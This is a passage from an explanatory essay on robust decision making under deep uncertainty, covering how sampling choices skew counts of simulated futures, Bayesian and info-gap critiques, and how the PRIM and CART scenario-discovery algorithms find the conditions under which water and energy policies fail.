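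The second step is arithmetic. Counting successes and dividing by n is the same as scoring each future 1 or 0 and averaging the scores, which is Laplace's rule from the previous section. The other steps are about what analysts do and are easiest to check with a single uncertain input.

Another invented town is uncertain only about how its river's flow will change. Its conservation plan fails if the flow drops by more than 10 per cent. Its pipeline plan breaks the budget unless the flow drops by more than 15 per cent, because the town must sell a lot of pipeline water to cover the fixed charges. Three analysts each choose a different range of flow changes and sample it evenly.

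| Range of change in flow | Conservation plan fails | Pipeline plan fails | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% to +10% | 33% | 83% | Conservation |
| −30% to +10% | 50% | 63% | Conservation |
| −50% to +10% | 67% | 42% | Pipeline |

In the second row, the range is 40 points wide and the conservation plan fails in the 20 points between −30 and −10, which is 50 per cent of the range. In the third row it fails in 40 points out of 60. Given the spread of projections that Werner and colleagues found for the Colorado, a careful analyst could defend any of these lower limits, but lowering the limit from −30 to −50 per cent changes which plan comes first. Running more futures would not settle the choice of limit, because each percentage is already exact for its range.

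Even when analysts agree on a range and sample it evenly, the share of futures in which a plan fails can depend on which quantity they sample. Suppose a plan fails if droughts come more often than once every eight years, and everyone agrees that they will come between once in four years and once in twenty. If the analyst samples the number of years between droughts evenly from 4 to 20, the plan fails in 25 per cent of futures, those with gaps shorter than 8 years. If the analyst instead samples the yearly chance of drought evenly from 5 to 25 per cent, the plan fails in 62.5 per cent of futures, those where the chance is above 12.5 per cent.

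### Does the failure condition stay put?

RDM analysts can answer all this well by reporting the conditions under which each plan fails instead of the percentages. In every row of the table, the conservation plan fails when the flow drops by more than 10 per cent, and the pipeline plan fails unless the flow drops by more than 15 per cent. Scenario discovery is meant to find such conditions, which come from the plans and the model and do not depend on the sampling.

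The answer assumes that the range reaches the point of failure. An analyst who sampled from −8 to +10 per cent would find no failures of the conservation plan and might report that it was robust. For finding failures, it seems better to make the range too wide than too narrow, because a range that is too wide distorts only the count.

With several inputs, following this advice spreads the futures thinly. If an analyst with ten inputs makes every range one and a half times as wide to be safe, the space of possible futures grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Of 1,000 evenly spread futures, only about 17 then fall within the original ranges. If the important boundary runs through that region, the analyst has very little data for locating it.

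Widening the ranges can also change which inputs look important. In the first town, the recycling plant at full output fails when river yield plus 20 is less than 0.9 times demand, whatever ranges the analyst chooses. If demand ranges from 100 to 125 and river yield from 80 to 100, demand can change the comparison by 22.5 units and the river by 20, so demand looks slightly more important. If the analyst lets river yield fall as low as 60, the river can change the comparison by 40 units and is clearly more important. A utility that could monitor only one of them would watch demand in the first case and the river in the second.

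Sampling river flow and water demand independently is a further assumption. Hot, dry years may both shrink the river and increase garden watering, which would make futures with low flow and high demand more common than they are in an independent sample. The failure line would stay in the same place, but more of the futures would fall on one side of it.

Quinn and colleagues (2020) tested whether these choices matter in a real basin, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Water planners often use a "scenario-neutral" approach. They vary inputs such as precipitation and population independently, treating all combinations as equally likely, and look for the inputs that most affect performance. Quinn's team modelled how drought would affect hundreds of holders of water rights in the Upper Colorado River Basin, repeating the analysis with four experimental designs. Some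 were informed by projections of future climate, some by reconstructions of the distant past, and some were centred on the conditions of the past century.

Depending on the design, the team could reach very different conclusions about who would run short of water and what planners should keep an eye on. Quinn and colleagues therefore doubted that the approach is neutral. Since nobody can know which set of futures is the most plausible, they recommended that planners work with several competing hypotheses.

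This weakens the RDM analysts' answer without refuting it. The model gives the same shortage for a given user in a given simulated future under any design. But planners cannot read thousands of futures one by one, so they rely on summaries, such as who is most exposed and what to monitor, and those summaries depend on the design. Later work on the same basin by Hadjimichael, Reed, Quinn and colleagues, summarised by PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, follows the advice to some extent. Their framework lets planners try different measures of impact and different kinds of drought before choosing which droughts to plan for.

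### The Bayesian reply, and what it leaves standing

Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with probabilities even when they have few data, would go further. They think anyone who has to choose relies on probabilities, even if they don't state them. In the second town, for example, suppose the two kinds of failure are equally bad. Both plans fail if the flow drops by between 10 and 15 per cent, so that range doesn't affect which plan is likelier to fail. The pipeline has the lower chance of failure only if a drop of more than 15 per cent is likelier than a drop of less than 10. A board that votes for the pipeline to avoid failure is therefore treating the larger drop as likelier, even if its members say they face deep uncertainty.

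Leonard Savage, who proposed the minimax regret rule, proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as if maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. Bayesians argue that if the probabilities are there anyway, it is better to write them down where others can criticise them. Choosing a range is already a probability judgement, because a range that stops at −50 per cent gives no weight to a drop of 60 per cent. An unsure analyst can state probabilities without false confidence by using a wide distribution, trying several priors and reporting how the choice changes. A uniform distribution ignores whatever the parties know. Studies of the Colorado all projected declines, for example, so it is odd to treat a 10 per cent increase as just as likely as a 10 per cent drop.

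Ranking strategies by counting futures produces an expected value with an accidental prior, so I think most readers would side with the Bayesian against anyone who does it. But RDM analysts have two ways of working that don't rely on the count.

One approach is to use sets of probability distributions, an idea taken from the theory of imprecise probabilities. The analyst considers every distribution that some party finds plausible and evaluates each strategy under each of them. Three advisers to the second town might see the river like this.

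| Adviser | Drop below 10% | Drop of 10–15% | Drop above 15% | Conservation fails | Pipeline fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 70% | 90% | 30% |

Readers can see what the advisers disagree about without averaging their views. Robalino and Lempert presented their climate results this way, in a graph with the probability of serious coordination failures on one axis and the probability of high climate damage on the other. They marked which strategy gave the higher expected output at each point, so readers could find their own beliefs on the graph. The combined strategy did better over the larger region, and the boundary lay at cost reductions much smaller than those already observed for wind, solar and gas turbines.

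Some RDM analysts then count the distributions and prefer the strategy that does best under the most of them. This brings back the original problem, because the count depends on which distributions are in the set. If the town hired two more advisers who agreed with the third, the pipeline would win by three distributions to one. The method avoids this problem only where one strategy does best, or nearly best, under every distribution in the set. Otherwise, the analyst can report which strategies do best under which distributions, but cannot settle the choice by counting.

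Methods other than RDM also use sets of distributions. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* combines several distributions linking policy choices to outcomes and aims for a good enough result. Kunreuther, Heal and Allen argue for robust methods in climate policy because there are no generally accepted distributions and the parties differ in how much risk they will tolerate. A Bayesian can tell one person how to be consistent, but can't use Savage's theorem to decide whose probabilities a group should use.

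The other approach is to consider probabilities last. A full Bayesian analysis of the carrots and sticks model would need a joint probability distribution over 30 inputs, most of them unfamiliar to legislators. The first town's board had to consider only whether the chance of a crowded and dry 2050 was above 25 per cent. Its members still made a probability judgement, as Bayesians say they must, but only one, and about something they understood.

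Even then some hidden weighting can remain. The break-even chance of 25 per cent rested on an average loss of $600 million in crowded and dry futures, four times the pipeline's cost. Suppose half of those sampled futures are mild and cost $300 million, and half are severe and cost $900 million. If severe futures are in fact three times as common as mild ones, the average loss is $750 million and the break-even chance drops to 20 per cent. If mild ones are three times as common, it rises to 33 per cent. The sampling still affects the break-even chance through the average loss, though much less than it would affect a straight count of futures. A cautious analyst would report both the 20 and the 33 per cent.

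### Starting from a best guess instead

Info-gap analysts measure how far reality can depart from a best guess before a strategy fails, instead of counting futures. Their results therefore depend on the guess and not on the outer range chosen for each input. With a best guess of a 5 per cent drop in flow, the conservation plan can tolerate a further drop of 5 points, while the pipeline plan fails at the guess itself. With a best guess of a 20 per cent drop, the conservation plan fails at the guess and the pipeline plan can tolerate some departure from it. When there are several inputs, analysts must also decide how many points of river loss count as the same distance as one point of growth in demand.

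Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied both methods to choosing a path for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might respond abruptly past an unknown threshold. They compared four strategies using a modified version of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy. In their version, the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, could suffer a costly collapse if carbon dioxide rose above an uncertain level.

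Hall and colleagues found that robust decision making and info-gap theory both represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures, and that users of both look for strategies whose performance is insensitive to that uncertainty. The methods differ in the order of the analysis, in how they handle imprecise information about probabilities, and in how they treat gains and losses. Info-gap theory has a separate measure of how favourable events must be to produce a windfall. The two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations, which is mildly reassuring, though one climate problem with four strategies can't show how often they would agree elsewhere.

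The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, reviewed a draft of the study on his website. His review, in Sniedovich (2011), *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, raises the same objection as McPhail and colleagues, that info-gap analysis covers only futures near the best guess. The draft used 2,662 combinations of uncertain values and four strategies, which makes 10,648 results. That is few enough to calculate them all, so he saw no reason to look only near one point. He also could not check the results, because the draft did not spell out the function that produced them.

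His tone is harsh (he calls the theory "voodoo"), but the distinction between robustness near a guess and robustness across the whole set is sound. Sniedovich also points out that Hall and Harvey (2009), writing about info-gap, assumed that values become less likely further from the estimate. That assumption would justify starting from the guess, but it is a judgement about likelihood, which info-gap theory is supposed to do without. Hall and colleagues wrote in the draft that neither method gives a strict ranking and that both inform the decision makers' judgement. Sniedovich replies by quoting other info-gap writers, and Hall himself, describing the theory as a way of ranking decisions.

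His preferred remedy, testing a strategy over the entire space of possibilities, is close to what RDM analysts do. But someone has to set the limits of that space, and the second town's three analysts disagreed about them.

### Failures outside the model

Hall and colleagues could study a collapse of the Atlantic circulation because someone had added it to DICE. Without that change, an analyst could have run the model through a million perfectly sampled futures and found no strategy that failed because of a collapse. Widening the input ranges would not have helped, since no input represented the collapse.

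*Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* credits RDM with bringing in previous unknowns, because thousands of simulated futures can reveal unexpected points of failure. The simulations can uncover unexpected combinations of conditions, such as the first town's crowded and dry futures, but not causes that the model leaves out. The town's model contains only demand, the river and the plant, so no run can include a chemical spill that closes the river intake for a month.

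In *Escape from model-land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith use "model-land" for the world inside a simulation, where whatever the model omits does not matter. They warn against confusing quantities calculated there with quantities in the real world. They think decisions hold up better when they rest on estimates of real-world quantities, with the uncertainty made plain, than when they rest on results that are optimal only within an imperfect model.

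Their warning applies to simulation in general, though part of it applies less to RDM analysts, who do not look for the single best strategy in a single best model. The share of futures in which a strategy passes is still a model-land quantity. If a plan passes in 99 per cent of runs, it performed acceptably in 99 per cent of the futures that the analysts thought to simulate, weighted as they happened to sample them. A failure that nobody put into the model might matter more than the remaining 1 per cent.

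Involving more people in the framing step might reduce this risk, though adding more runs cannot. An engineer who has seen a spill close an intake can ask for it to be included, and the analysts can then add it to the ensemble with a size and duration. Assumption-Based Planning, which uses interviews and close reading of the plan, may work better here than any sampling design, because a planner can question the assumption that the intake stays open without having a model of what might close it.

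## How PRIM finds the conditions under which a strategy fails

The invented town's 18 futures fit on one page, so its board could find the "crowded and dry" region by reading down the list. Most RDM analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, to find such regions among thousands of runs. Friedman and Fisher (1999) presented it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*, where a "bump" is a region of the inputs in which some output is unusually high on average. RDM analysts mark each failing future 1 and every other future 0, so the average in a region is the share of its futures that fail.

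The idea of deriving scenarios from such a search goes back to Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. Planners have usually written their scenarios first and then tested plans against them. Groves and Lempert, working on water management in California, instead ran simulation models many times and used statistical analysis of the results to identify the scenarios that mattered most to the choice at hand. Benjamin Bryant, a doctoral student of Lempert's, then built software to do this. PRIM was not designed for scenario discovery, as Bryant (2009) explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, so he added measures and checks it lacked.

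### Trimming a box

Suppose the town's utility replaces its simple model with one that has ten uncertain inputs. It simulates the recycling plant plan in 1,000 futures, and the plan fails in 180 of them, or 18 per cent.

PRIM starts with a box that holds all 1,000 futures. A box sets a lowest and a highest value for each input, so ten inputs give it 20 sides. At each side, PRIM considers cutting off a thin slice, the fraction α of the box's futures with the most extreme values of that input. If α is 5 per cent, each slice holds 50 futures. PRIM then cuts off the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the rest of the box. Seven of the 20 possible cuts might look like this.

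| Slice of 50 futures | Failures in the slice | Share of failures in the box without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest demand | 2 | 18.7% |
| Highest river yield | 3 | 18.6% |
| Highest plant output | 6 | 18.3% |
| Highest electricity price | 9 | 18.0% |
| Lowest plant output | 13 | 17.6% |
| Lowest river yield | 27 | 16.1% |
| Highest demand | 31 | 15.7% |

If an input has nothing to do with failure, a slice of its range should hold about 5 per cent of the failures, which is nine, as it does for the electricity price. The lowest-demand slice holds only two, so PRIM removes it. This raises the box's lower limit on demand from 100 to about 101 and leaves 950 futures, 178 of them failures. PRIM then repeats the comparison on these 950, with slices of about 48 futures.

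The whole procedure, as RDM analysts use it, looks like this:

```
remaining = all futures
repeat
    box = limits wide enough to hold every remaining future
    while the box holds more than a set minimum of futures
        for each input
            mark the fraction α of the box's futures with the lowest values
            mark the fraction α of the box's futures with the highest values
        cut off the marked slice that leaves the highest share of failures
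        record the new box
    the analyst and the client choose one of the recorded boxes
    while some thin slice just outside the box would raise its share of failures
        add the best such slice to the box
    take the box's futures out of remaining
until the search finds no useful box
```

Friedman and Fisher's names for the three stages are peeling, pasting and covering.

Each trim keeps 95 per cent of the futures in the box, so after L trims the box holds a fraction 0.95ᴸ of the original 1,000. Reaching 250 futures takes about 27 trims, and reaching 150 takes about 37. In general, if each trim removes a fraction α, the fraction left after L trims is β = (1 − α)ᴸ. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) uses this relation to set the number of trims.

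Suppose that in the town's case the first 27 trims are split about equally between removing futures with low demand and removing futures with high river yield. The remaining box covers the upper half of the demand range (above 112.5 units) and the lower half of the river yield range (below 90). It holds 250 futures, and the strategy fails in 162 of them. The next ten trims tighten both limits a little and add a third, leaving futures with demand above 115, river yield below 89 and plant output below about 19.3. This box holds 150 futures, with 135 failures. The other seven inputs have no limits, so a reader can ignore them.

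Pasting undoes trims that later trims have made unnecessary. PRIM set part of the limit on demand while the box still included many wet futures, in which moderate demand did no harm. Now that the wet futures are gone, nearly all of the few futures just below the limit might fail. Suppose the best slice outside the 150-future box holds eight futures. If all eight fail, adding them gives 143 failures out of 158, which raises the share from 90 to 90.5 per cent, and PRIM extends the box. If only seven fail, the share drops to 89.9 per cent and PRIM leaves the box unchanged. Pasting often changes little. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, left it out of their main comparisons and found that this made no significant difference to their results.

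### Why the slices are thin

The algorithm is called "patient" because it removes thin slices. A method that halved the box each time would go from 1,000 futures to 500, 250 and 125, passing the 150 mark on its third cut, so it would have only three chances to adjust to the data. Halving the box on an input that has nothing to do with failure would also lose about 90 of the 180 failures, compared with about nine for a 5 per cent trim.

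Halving can also miss an important input. The town's adaptive strategy builds the pipeline only when demand passes 115. Suppose this strategy fails in 60 of the 1,000 futures, all with demand between 110 and 115, because the town is already short of water but demand has not reached the trigger. If the 60 failures are spread evenly over that band, cutting the range of 100 to 125 at its midpoint of 112.5 leaves 30 in each half. The share of failures in each half is 6 per cent, the same as before the cut, so demand appears not to matter. PRIM trims the futures with demand near 100, which contain no failures, then those near 125, and continues inwards from both ends. After about 31 trims on demand alone, the box holds some 200 futures and the share of failures is near 30 per cent.

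Tree methods such as CART, which split the futures repeatedly, avoid the worst of this by choosing where to place each cut. Friedman and Fisher call them semi-greedy.

PRIM can remove a large part of the box in one step, instead of its usual thin slice, when an input has only two values. Suppose one of the town's inputs is whether the neighbouring county renews its contract to sell water. It renews in 500 futures, which contain 60 failures, and refuses in the other 500, which contain 120. A slice cannot divide futures with the same value, so any cut on this input removes half the box. Removing the 500 futures with a renewal raises the share of failures from 18 to 24 per cent, while trimming low demand raises it to 18.7 per cent. Under the usual rule PRIM removes the renewals, and a third of the failures leave the box. Bryant's software, sdtoolkit, offers another rule that divides the improvement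 by the number of futures removed. The contract cut gains 6 points for 500 futures, or 0.012 points each. The trim on demand gains 0.74 points for 50 futures, or 0.015 each, so under this rule PRIM trims demand instead.

Very thin slices can also cause errors, because each contains few futures. sdtoolkit's documentation suggests an α of about 5 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, PRIM needs only 18 trims to get from 1,000 futures to 150. At 5 per cent it needs 37, and the last slices hold about eight futures each. Arzamasov and Böhm trace wrong cuts to the error in estimating a slice's share of failures from so few futures. If the strategy fails in half of all possible futures in a slice, the standard error of that estimate is 7 percentage points with 50 futures and 18 points with eight. Late in the sequence, chance therefore considerably influences which side PRIM trims, and PRIM can put a limit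 on an input that has no real effect.

### Choosing among the boxes

PRIM leaves the analyst with a long sequence of boxes, each a little smaller than the last. Analysts compare them on three measures:

- coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures;
- density = failures inside the box ÷ futures inside the box;
- interpretability, which has no agreed formula but falls as the number of boxes and of limited inputs rises.

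Coverage and density are what machine learning researchers call recall and precision. The two boxes from the town's sequence score as follows.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density | Limited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 27 trims | 250 | 162 | 90% | 65% | 2 |
| After 37 trims | 150 | 135 | 75% | 90% | 3 |

Coverage and density conflict partly because of the shape of the failure region. In the town's first, simple model, with the plant at full output, the plan fails when river yield plus 20 is less than 0.9 times demand. On a graph of demand against river yield, those failures fill a triangle in one corner. A box has sides parallel to the axes, so it can't match a triangle. The smallest box that holds the whole triangle has 100 per cent coverage but only 50 per cent density, and the largest box that fits inside the triangle has 100 per cent density but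 only 50 per cent coverage. Running more futures would not remove this conflict. The boxes after 27 and 37 trims are compromises between coverage and density.

PRIM cannot choose the best compromise between coverage and density, because someone has to decide how much coverage a point of density is worth. Bryant concluded that no all-purpose formula for this exists, and that the software should instead present the best available combinations for people to choose from. Kwakkel (2018) makes a related criticism in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, pointing out that the search has several aims but PRIM optimizes only density. People consider coverage and interpretability afterwards, when they look through the results.

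The town board's choice between the two boxes depends on the 100 futures that are in the larger box but not the smaller. The plan fails in 27 of them. If the board chose the larger box, it would build the pipeline in all 100. At the earlier figures of $150 million for the pipeline and $600 million for a failure, this would cost $15 billion in total and avoid $16.2 billion in losses, a small gain. A board member who thought a failure would cost only $500 million would put the avoided losses at $13.5 billion and prefer the smaller box. Both calculations treat the 100 futures as equally likely. To choose between the boxes, an algorithm would have to assume a cost of failure and a set of probabilities, which the parties disagree about.

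Some reasons for choosing a box are harder to quantify. A utility that intends to announce a drought emergency whenever conditions enter the box will want a high density, so that there are few false alarms. A regulator checking whether the plan is safe may worry more about the 45 failures outside the smaller box than about the 88 harmless futures inside the larger one. A board that has to explain the result at a public meeting may prefer two conditions to three. The analyst therefore has to choose among the available boxes with the client, who knows what the box is for.

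Density depends on how the futures were sampled, so a density of 90 per cent doesn't mean that the town has a 90 per cent chance of failure whenever conditions fall inside the box.

Once the parties have chosen a box, PRIM removes the futures inside it and searches the rest. If the town chooses the smaller box, 850 futures remain, of which 45 (5.3 per cent) are failures. A second search might find a box of 30 futures, 24 of them failures, in which the plant opens at least eight years late and demand is above 110. This box has a density of 80 per cent and raises total coverage to 159 of the 180 failures, or 88 per cent. The board now has a "late plant" scenario as well as a "crowded and dry" one, but also two more conditions to explain.

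If the board had started with the larger box, only 18 failures would have remained among 750 futures, and a second search might have found nothing. The second box's density also depends on the first box because, according to the sdtoolkit documentation, it counts only the futures outside earlier boxes. Where two boxes overlap, the second one's density therefore does not include the shared part.

### A target of 25 per cent renewable energy

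A proposal in the 2000s would have required the United States to get 25 per cent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. In RAND's *Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions of Increasing Renewable-Energy Use* (2008), Toman, Griffin and Lempert found that the country could meet this target without much extra spending only if renewable technology and biomass production improved significantly.

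RAND's simulation balanced supply and demand in the 2025 electricity and transport fuel markets, which were linked because both could use biomass (crops and plant waste). Lempert (2008), in *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions*, gives the details. The researchers ran the simulation on a Latin hypercube sample of 2,582 futures, varying the costs of wind, solar and geothermal power, the supply of biomass, the cost of turning it into fuel and how strongly buyers respond to prices. The federal Energy Information Administration had estimated that the target would raise spending by $9 billion on electricity and $68 billion on motor fuel. The increases in RAND's runs spread widely around both figures.

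A few inputs accounted for most of that spread. In the electricity market, a box that limited the capital cost of wind power, the rise in wind costs as more sites are used, and the response of demand to price had 67 per cent coverage and 70 per cent density. In the fuel market, a box that limited only the cost of making biofuel and the response of demand had 84 per cent coverage and 83 per cent density.

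Bryant and Lempert (2010) used the same policy to introduce their version of scenario discovery in *Thinking inside the box*. Their dataset had 882 runs and nine uncertain inputs, all from the fuel side of the model. The cases of interest were the 89 runs, about a tenth, in which the target turned out to be costly. Bryant later shared the data, and *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, repeats the analysis with α at 10 per cent. The tutorial's figures, which appear below, differ slightly from the published ones because the two programs handle details such as ties differently.

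| Box | Limited inputs | Runs inside | Costly runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last box in the sequence | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Box 21 | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Box 21 without its weakest limit | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

The last box in the sequence has a density of 1, meaning that every run inside it is costly, and PRIM would return it unless someone chose another. This box restricts six of the nine inputs and contains half of the costly runs. Bryant and Lempert chose a box much earlier in the sequence, and the tutorial's box 21 is modeled on theirs.

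### Checking the limits

Some of box 21's four limits could be accidents of the sample, so Bryant and Lempert used two checks. In the resampling check, the software reruns PRIM on random subsets of the futures, usually half of them at a time. From each new sequence of boxes, it takes the one whose coverage is closest to the original box's and notes which inputs have limits. It does the same for density. If an input is limited in nearly every rerun, its limit in the original box is probably not an accident.

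The other check produces a quasi-p-value for each limit. It compares the box with the larger box that results from removing that limit and leaving the others in place. If the larger box has density q, and the original box holds T futures of which H are failures, the quasi-p-value is the chance of getting at least H failures in T independent draws when each draw fails with probability q:

Σₖ₌ₕᵀ C(T, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, with the sum starting at k = H.

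A small quasi-p-value means that the limit raises the density by more than chance would easily explain. It is called "quasi" because an ordinary p-value assumes that the box was fixed before anyone saw the data, whereas PRIM uses the data to choose limits that make the density high. This makes the evidence for every limit look stronger than it is.

The tutorial's resampling check used ten more runs of PRIM, which gave these results for the four inputs that have limits in box 21. The ranges come from Lempert's 2008 slides.

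| Input | Range tested | Limit in box 21 | Reruns with a limit on it | Quasi-p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of cheap biomass, million tons | 450 to 1,000 | below 756 | 10 of 10 | 0.000005 |
| Price elasticity of fuel demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | above −0.42 | 10 of 10 | below 0.000001 |
| Backstop price of biomass, dollars per ton | 90 to 200 | above 150 | 10 of 10 | below 0.000001 |
| Cost of producing cellulosic fuel, dollars per unit of input | 67 to 134 | above 73 | 9 of 10 | 0.16 |

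An elasticity of −0.2 means that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces fuel use by 0.2 per cent, so the box covers futures in which drivers hardly cut back. The backstop price is what further biomass costs once the cheap supply runs out. Of the five inputs that box 21 does not limit, the yield of cellulosic fuel (made from grasses, wood and other plant matter) and the electricity generated alongside it each appeared in two of the ten reruns, and the other three appeared in none.

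The first three limits easily pass both checks, but the fourth passes only one. Its quasi-p-value is 0.16 (T = 87, H = 67, q = 68/95), so the tutorial drops it as not significant, even though PRIM put a limit on the same input in nine out of ten reruns.

The resampling check is probably the better guide here. Removing the limit on production cost adds eight runs to the box, and only one of them is costly, compared with 72 per cent of all runs in the larger box. If eight of the 95 runs in that box were picked at random, the chance of getting so few costly ones would be about 1 in 2,000. PRIM did not pick at random but took the best of up to 18 slices, and allowing for that raises the chance to something like 1 in 100, which is still low. The quasi-p-value does not reflect this because 87 of the 95 runs are in both boxes, so the boxes will have similar densities whatever the limit does. A limit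 that removes only a few runs can therefore fail the test even when its effect is real.

Dropping the limit on production cost may still have been right. It lowers density by five points, raises coverage by one, and leaves a scenario that a legislator can remember in one sentence: the target is likely to be expensive if cheap biomass is scarce, additional biomass is expensive, and drivers keep buying fuel when the price goes up. But the reason for dropping the limit is simplicity, and an analyst would be wrong to tell the legislator that production cost makes no difference.

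The tutorial then removed the 95 runs and searched again. The remaining 787 runs included 21 costly ones, and the search stopped because the best second box scored 0.35, below the required minimum of 0.8. (The tutorial calls this score coverage, but it is presumably density, since no whole number of runs out of 21 or 89 gives it, while 17 costly runs out of 48 does.) Nearly a quarter of the costly runs therefore belong to no scenario. They are scattered among the remaining runs, at fewer than 3 in every 100, and a legislator who planned only around the three conditions would be unprepared for them.

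Lempert's 2008 slides list limits of the simulation that neither check could detect. It covered only the year 2025, not how the country would get there, and it left out the incentive a target gives companies to develop new technology. If the target had made biofuel cheaper, some of the 89 costly runs would have been affordable, and PRIM would have drawn a different box.

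## Other algorithms, and how far their answers can be trusted

PRIM can only draw boxes, which it builds by trimming one side at a time. This works badly when the failures fill some other shape or lie in several places, and with few runs, some of the box's limits will be due to chance. Researchers have proposed a series of replacements and repairs since 2008, but *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) reports that analysts have taken up few of them. The exception is a different rule for choosing the slice to trim, which helps when data mix numerical inputs with yes-or-no ones, such as whether the neighbouring county renews its contract. It spread because the most popular software package made it the default.

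### Failure regions that are not box-shaped

In the town's first model, with the plant at full output, the failures fill a triangle, so no box can have both full coverage and full density. The failure condition, river yield + 20 < 0.9 × demand, is the same as 0.9 × demand − river yield > 20. If the analyst gives PRIM that difference as an extra input, one limit on it captures every failure and nothing else.

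Dalal and colleagues (2013) automated this idea in PCA-PRIM. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most, and PCA-PRIM uses them as new axes before trimming starts. For the town's triangle, with both ranges scaled to the same length, the direction of greatest spread among the failures is about three degrees from the true failure line, so a single limit on one of the new axes would do nearly as well as the analyst's own. Dalal's group tested the method on ten synthetic datasets, eight with five inputs and two with fifteen. According to ter Horst and colleagues, Dalal's group tilted the failure regions on purpose, though at least one of the ten is an ordinary box. Such a test can show that rotation works on tilted regions, but not how often real models have them.

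PCA-PRIM rotates the whole dataset once, so it can't follow a curved boundary, and it handles yes-or-no inputs poorly. Its rules are also hard to explain. ter Horst and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring 0.6 × GDP growth − 0.4 × fuel price + 1.2 × investment risk to stay below 2.5, which few people at a public meeting could check against their own experience. The town's difference is easier to explain because it is roughly the gap between what people use and what the river supplies. An analyst who knows the model well enough to define such a quantity is probably better off adding it by hand.

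Logistic regression also handles slanted boundaries. It estimates the chance of failure in each future as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where the x's are the inputs and the computer picks the b's that fit the runs best. The futures with a given p lie on a straight line (or a flat surface, with more inputs), so the method suits the triangle. In its simple form, though, it assumes that risk rises or falls steadily with each input. The town's adaptive strategy failed in 60 of 1,000 futures, all with demand between 110 and 115. That band sits in the exact middle of the demand range, so a logistic regression on demand would give a 6 per cent chance of failure everywhere and miss the problem, which PRIM finds. Several groups used logistic regression for scenario discovery between 2018 and 2020, but ter Horst and colleagues consider its merits relative to PRIM still unclear. Its p is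 also a share of the sampled futures, with all the hidden weighting that implies, although it looks like a forecast.

### Decision trees

CART (Classification and Regression Trees) is the main alternative to PRIM. It cuts the futures in two at the input and value that make the two groups purest, then cuts each group the same way, and so on. The usual measure of purity is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of failures in a group. The town's 1,000 futures include 180 failures, so their impurity is 0.295. Cutting on the contract leaves 60 failures in one half and 120 in the other, which lowers the average impurity only to 0.288. Suppose cutting demand at 112.5 puts 168 of the failures in the upper half. The average then falls to 0.247, so CART cuts on demand. A second cut, on river yield at 90, gives the same two-limit box that PRIM reached after 27 trims.

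CART can only approximate the slanted side of the triangle with a staircase of small boxes, which someone then has to join into a usable scenario. An early cut also affects all the cuts below it, so a slightly different sample can produce a very different tree.

Lempert, Bryant and Bankes (2008) ran the first comparison of CART and PRIM for scenario discovery. They tested both on four known shapes made of tapered and intersecting barrels, in three and in ten dimensions, so that they could check the answers. They found that CART needs no human choices but tends to produce many boxes, while PRIM needs more interaction but less cleanup afterwards. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the later view that CART often scores better on coverage and density but may need an unworkable number of regions to do so.

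ter Horst and colleagues repeated the contest with a third competitor, HHCART(D), a tree whose cuts can slant. Each algorithm got 10,000 futures, with two inputs and a blurred boundary, for two shapes: a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, and a barbell (two discs joined by a bar).

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
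| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D), four levels of cuts | 1 | 88% | 79% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D), six levels of cuts | 3 | 83% | 83% |

They conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, but the table supports this only for readers who care a lot about simplicity. On the barbell, the harmonic mean of coverage and density, a common way to combine them, is 79 for PRIM and 83 for the other three results. On the rectangle, the slanting tree leads by two or three points on the same measure. PRIM's answers are simpler because they are one or two plain boxes, while the slanting tree's single barbell region takes four inequalities that each mix both inputs. The researchers also picked PRIM's boxes by hand, and they could see the target shape. The test used only two inputs, so it doesn't show how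 the algorithms perform with thirty, although the benchmark allows for that many.

### Several regions, and inputs that move together

PRIM looks for a second region by deleting the futures in the first box and searching again. On the barbell this found both discs but not the bar, because no box around the bar was dense enough. EMA Workbench also offers a procedure from Guivarch and colleagues (2016), which keeps the first box's futures in the data but relabels them as no longer of interest. In the town's case, the second search would cover all 1,000 futures, 45 of them marked as failures, instead of the 850 left after deletion. The 150 relabelled futures lower the density of any box that includes them, so the second box tends to avoid the first. This makes the scenarios tidier but could cut a real condition short, for example if a late plant causes failure at every level of demand, including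 levels already in the "crowded and dry" box.

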